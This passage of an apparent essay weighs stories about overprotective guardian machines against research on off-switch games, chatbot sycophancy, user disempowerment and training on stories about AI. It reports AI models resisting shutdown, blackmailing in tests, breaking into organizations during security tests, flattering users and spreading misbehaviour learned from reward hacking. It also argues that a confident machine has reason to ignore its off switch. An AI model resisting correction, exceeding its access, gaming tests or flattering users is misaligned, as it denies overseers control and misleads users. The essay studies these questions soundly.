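Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied what they called transportation, in which a story absorbs a reader's attention, feelings and imagination together. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs tended to agree with the story, including beliefs about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Presenting the story as fact rather than fiction made no clear difference. Absorption may not have caused all of the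 agreement, since people who already worried about such attacks could have found the story more gripping.

Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and later tested their general knowledge. People repeated false answers from the stories, and often thought they had known them beforehand. A reader of Williamson is unlikely to end up believing in rhodomagnetism, but she might more easily absorb a background assumption, such as that a powerful machine will have one permanent rule, and later forget where she got it.

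Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's (2016) meta-analysis of experiments found that stories moved people's beliefs and attitudes towards the story's point of view. The average effect was small, and it wasn't reliably weaker for fiction than for fact. The experiments didn't test stories about guardian machines, but they give no reason to think that labelling a story as fiction in *Astounding* stopped it from influencing readers.

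This is a problem for the argument from horror, because a reader's reaction is supposed to reveal values she already had. If the story has changed her values, or her beliefs about machines, her reaction partly reflects Williamson's views. Nozick's question has less of this problem because it has hardly any plot and no frightened hero, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that *The Matrix* may still influence people's answers, since the machines in that film have enslaved humanity and Nozick's haven't.

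### From values to machines

The experiments support the modest claim that most people give some weight to whether their lives are real, that many would give up a real life for enough happiness, and that a good part of their initial refusal comes from habit, loyalty to other people or distrust of the equipment. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) goes further, citing risk aversion as well as status quo bias as an alternative to Nozick's explanation. But Rowland told participants that the machine was safe and that Boris's two lives would be equally happy, and they still overwhelmingly chose the real one.

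A reader's horror is not evidence about what a real machine would do. The reader is reacting to the words on the page, which are the same whether or not real guardian machines would ever operate on discontented people. The horror is therefore equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Widespread horror at Two Rivers should indirectly make that particular ending slightly less likely. The people who build machines read stories too, so if nearly everyone is horrified, the builders probably are as well, and they will try to avoid that outcome. But they would have to be horrified before they finish the machine, unlike Sledge, and know how to put what they feel into its goal.

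The surveys also suggest that no single way of life would suit everyone. In Weijers's first 2062 scenario, 58 percent thought they should stay out and 42 percent that they should go in. A guardian machine would override the first group if it plugged everybody in and the second if it banned the machines.

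## Which parts of the stories have support outside fiction?

People can use theory and existing AI systems to judge what a real guardian machine might do. Today's chatbots are far weaker than Williamson's humanoids, but companies train them to be helpful, and ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. Researchers can therefore check some of the stories' mechanisms against real behaviour.

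### Would a machine leave its off switch alone?

Sledge, Lawrence and Hanna each build a machine that ends up beyond their control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game between a human and a robot to study when a machine would have a reason to put itself beyond human control. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan without waiting for her, for example after disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to switch it off or let it go ahead.

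Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, provided she knows whether the plan is good, because she will stop it only if it is bad.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone and letting the person decide whether to use it. It doesn't need a rule about obedience, because its goal is a good result for her and her decision is evidence of what that would be. A switch that only lightning might trip would be no use to the robot, since lightning is no more likely to strike when the robot's plan is bad than when it is good.

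If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking. Asking becomes a cost as soon as there is any chance that she will stop the plan by mistake. Let p be the robot's confidence that the plan is good and e the probability that she makes the wrong choice. Waiting beats acting when

20(1 − p)(1 − e) > 10pe

The left side is the loss she prevents by stopping a bad plan, and the right side is the benefit she throws away by stopping a good one. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate:

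| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Highest human error rate at which it still asks |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used a more realistic kind of error, in which people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch working only if the machine is uncertain.

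A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off button, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. The humanoids treat every adult in Two Rivers like that toddler. They are sure they know what harm is, and they think anyone who wants to drive or cook is making a mistake. In the game, a machine with those two beliefs has a reason to ignore Sledge even when he is right.

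### Where the game's assumptions fail

The game assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building a machine with this aim is a difficult open problem. The humanoids aim instead to carry out the Prime Directive, so when Underhill objects, they learn that he is unhappy but not that the directive is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out another limit, which applies to CelestAI. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from what she does with the switch. A robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. CelestAI can read an uploaded mind directly, so it has little need to wait for anyone's decision. Even a robot that starts out uncertain will have less reason to defer as it learns more.

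The machine may also know things that the human doesn't. Suppose a household robot smells gas and opens the windows in January, and its owner, who can't smell anything, reaches for the off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to machines with private information. According to a summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), even a machine with the right goal may then resist being shut down. This is a problem for people who favor guardian machines, because such a machine would nearly always know more than the people it guards.

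Making a machine as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve these problems, because the machine would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the more things a robot could do, the more usefulness it loses by being kept deferential, and Prime Intellect can do almost anything. Clark describes a later finding that a machine that understands an imperfectly rational person well can serve her better by sometimes disobeying her. A defender of guardian machines could welcome that finding, but the humanoids would probably justify their own disobedience the same way.

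Other theorists have tried to make a machine accept shutdown without relying on its doubts. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it will accept changes. Clark also describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for a machine with no preference about how long it runs. These designs may not work in practice, but they are a reason to think lock-out is avoidable.

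The theory therefore gives good support to the claim that a machine has a reason to resist correction if it is sure of its goal and distrusts human judgement. Prime Intellect fits this description when it rejects Lawrence's limit. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models from several companies have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down in tests. But Williamson put the humanoids' brain out of reach, whereas companies run today's models on their own computers and regularly retrain or replace them.

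### Approval as a stand-in for what people want

OpenAI made one such correction in April 2025. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, within days of release because the updated model flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The mistake is similar to the one Williams saw in Prime Intellect, which had no goals deeper than people's immediate desires. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating is a stand-in for how much an answer helped. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want to save the friendship but still rate an answer higher if it blames the friend. If enough people do this, a model trained on their ratings will learn to take the user's side.

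In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured this flattery in 11 models. The models approved of what users had done 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. The Decoder reported one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

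In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51 percent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments to find out whether flattery affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel and imagined that they were involved. In another, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of conversation. Some got a flattering AI and others got one that was readier to disagree. The table compares the first group with the second:

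| Effect of flattery | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How right participants thought they were | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair things | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants who received flattery also rated the answers about 9 percent better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on ratings, or wants customers to return, therefore has a reason to keep some of the flattery. The published version in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all, and the effects were in the same direction.

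The evidence that approval is a poor measure of help is strong, since it comes from many models and from controlled experiments. The harm is less certain, because Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do and did not follow them to see whether they lost friends. In the live conversations, willingness to make amends fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

A flattering chatbot slightly distorts its users' values. It serves only part of what they want and leaves them a little less interested in the rest. CelestAI does something similar when it tells David that women have lied to him about wanting a nice man. CelestAI does this as part of a plan for David, but a chatbot can flatter without a plan because its training favoured answers people like.

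This evidence supports Williams's and Iceman's stories more than Williamson's. Training on approval discourages smothering, because users would give terrible ratings to a chatbot that told Aurora to put down the kitchen knife. Williamson's humanoids don't need people's approval because they own the bank.

### Handing over decisions

People can also lose control of their lives by giving decisions away. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used an automated tool that rates and summarizes conversations while protecting users' privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

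Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that at least one of three things is true: their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might let an AI write her letter to the planning office. If the letter doesn't express her view, her action doesn't fit her values, even though she still holds them.

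After the surgery in Williamson's story, Sledge meets the first two conditions, since he believes a false story about a tumour and no longer values what he used to. Underhill meets only the third, because he knows what has happened and hates it, but has to fold his hands and claim to be happy. Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment in itself. By their definition, a sailor with satellite navigation isn't disempowered by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Underhill's loss of carpentry would count only if working with his hands was part of living by his values, which it seems to have been.

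Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. Even a low rate affects many people on a large service. If a chatbot handled 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 2,000 could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, there would be 50,000 such conversations a day.

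Some users asked the chatbot to script their love life completely. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote messages for them to send, including emojis, and gave instructions such as to wait three or four hours. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some later regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what people did after a conversation ended. Among conversations on which users left feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the people who leave feedback may have changed. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found about flattery.

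People in Two Rivers also begin by accepting a convenient service. But the humanoids soon start taking decisions away from people who want to make their own, whereas the Claude users were asking for instructions. The study is therefore better evidence for the first half of Williamson's story than for the second. Sharma and colleagues also warn about sincere care. They think an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, "however well-intentioned" it is. This warning is part of their argument for measuring disempowerment, and they don't give a rate for it.

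*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, describes how the same thing might happen to a whole society. As Sharma and colleagues summarize it, AI systems outcompete people in one role after another, in the economy and in culture. Companies and institutions respond to people's wishes partly because they need people, so people lose the ability to steer them as that need shrinks. Underhill's bank, his trucking company and Sledge's lawyers all go over to the humanoids in this way, without resistance.

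If Kulveit's argument is right, Williamson's takeover is more believable, but the argument is about the future and nobody has observed its conclusion. Ordinary competition could push people aside even if every AI were indifferent to them, so the argument supports the story's loss of human agency but not the idea that a machine's kindness would cause it.

### Nine words and 22,000

The humanoids' directive is nine words long. Nobody trains today's language models by giving them one such written goal, as Iceman acknowledged in 2023. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including complaints about interfering parents and fussy officials. Its developers then train it further with examples, ratings and written guidance.

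In January 2026, Anthropic published roughly 22,000 words of guidance for Claude, which it calls a constitution. The constitution treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and it asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It also warns against flattery and against encouraging people to rely on Claude when this isn't good for them. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, and Sledge left out nearly all of this guidance.

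The constitution is good evidence that at least one developer has thought about smothering and doesn't want it, but weaker evidence of how a model will behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that written guidance can matter a great deal. Two models given identical later training adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different guidance. But Kutasov and colleagues noticed that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself. They took this as a sign that the model hadn't fully adopted the character the constitution describes.

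*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may start to misbehave in unrelated ways. To try to prevent this, researchers used documents to teach a model that such cheating was compatible with good behaviour. The model stated the belief and defended it in debate, but the misbehaviour still spread. A caring machine might likewise explain very well why paternalism is wrong and still lock someone out of the kitchen for their own good.

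The most serious AI incidents of 2026 don't resemble Williamson's story. They were break-ins by AI agents, and nobody suggested that the agents did it because they cared too much about the people affected. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the software company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured security tests.

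### Do stories about AI change AI?

Language models learn from text, including science fiction about machines that turn against people or overprotect them. A model may learn to predict that AIs will behave as they do in these stories, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four fairly small models from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The artificial documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

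Each model then answered questions in which an AI could choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second:

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
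| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they still helped after the models were trained further. After that further training, even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging attempt with a more capable model. The researchers added 230,000 of the same documents and then trained the model to reason. The documents still affected its answers to multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, but the effect was smaller. In more realistic conversations, there was no consistent difference between a model that had read about good AIs and one that had read about bad AIs.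 When the models carried out tasks on their own, they were indistinguishable on average. The model that had read about bad AIs did better on one of the conversation tests, which scored respect for human agency, among other things. The researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that reading about failures might make them easier for a model to recognize and avoid.

Anthropic had more success with stories. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that earlier versions of Claude had learned what to expect of AIs largely from science fiction, and would sometimes treat a test as the opening of a dramatic story. They used a language model to help write stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Together with documents about the constitution, these stories reduced a model's rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult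 conversations. The drop in blackmail doesn't show how much the stories did by themselves, but in a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

Models can even pick up habits from stories with no AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model did the same in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

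The models also copied some characters more than others. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant mostly talked about bees. If this holds for fiction in general, the polite, tireless humanoids of "With Folded Hands" might influence a chatbot more than the Terminator does. That is speculation, because the experiment used human characters with artificial habits. It also used thousands of stories written for the experiment, while "With Folded Hands" is one novelette among trillions of words of training data.

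### Why influence isn't prediction

Suppose a false rumour spreads that a bank is about to fail. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumour helped cause the failure, but whoever started it knew nothing about the bank's accounts, and the same rumour could have ruined a sound bank. The way to find out which banks are weak is still to look at their accounts.

If "With Folded Hands" made some future machine more protective, Williamson would have influenced that machine without having foreseen it, because in 1947 he couldn't have known that people would train machines on old magazines. A hopeful story in the same training text could have just as much influence, and in the experiment by Tice and colleagues the hopeful documents had more. Someone estimating the risk should therefore count the story as one small cause among many and measure its effect by experiment, without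 taking its influence as evidence that the plot is accurate.

The effect might not be in the expected direction. Williamson's story makes the humanoids' protection horrifying, so a model might learn from it that a good machine avoids smothering people. Or it might learn that very capable machines forbid ordinary activities such as cooking. The documents in these experiments mostly concern AIs that deceive people, seek power or evade control, and the helpful AIs in them are simply good, so they give little idea of what a model would learn from a machine that is helpful and sincere but wrong.
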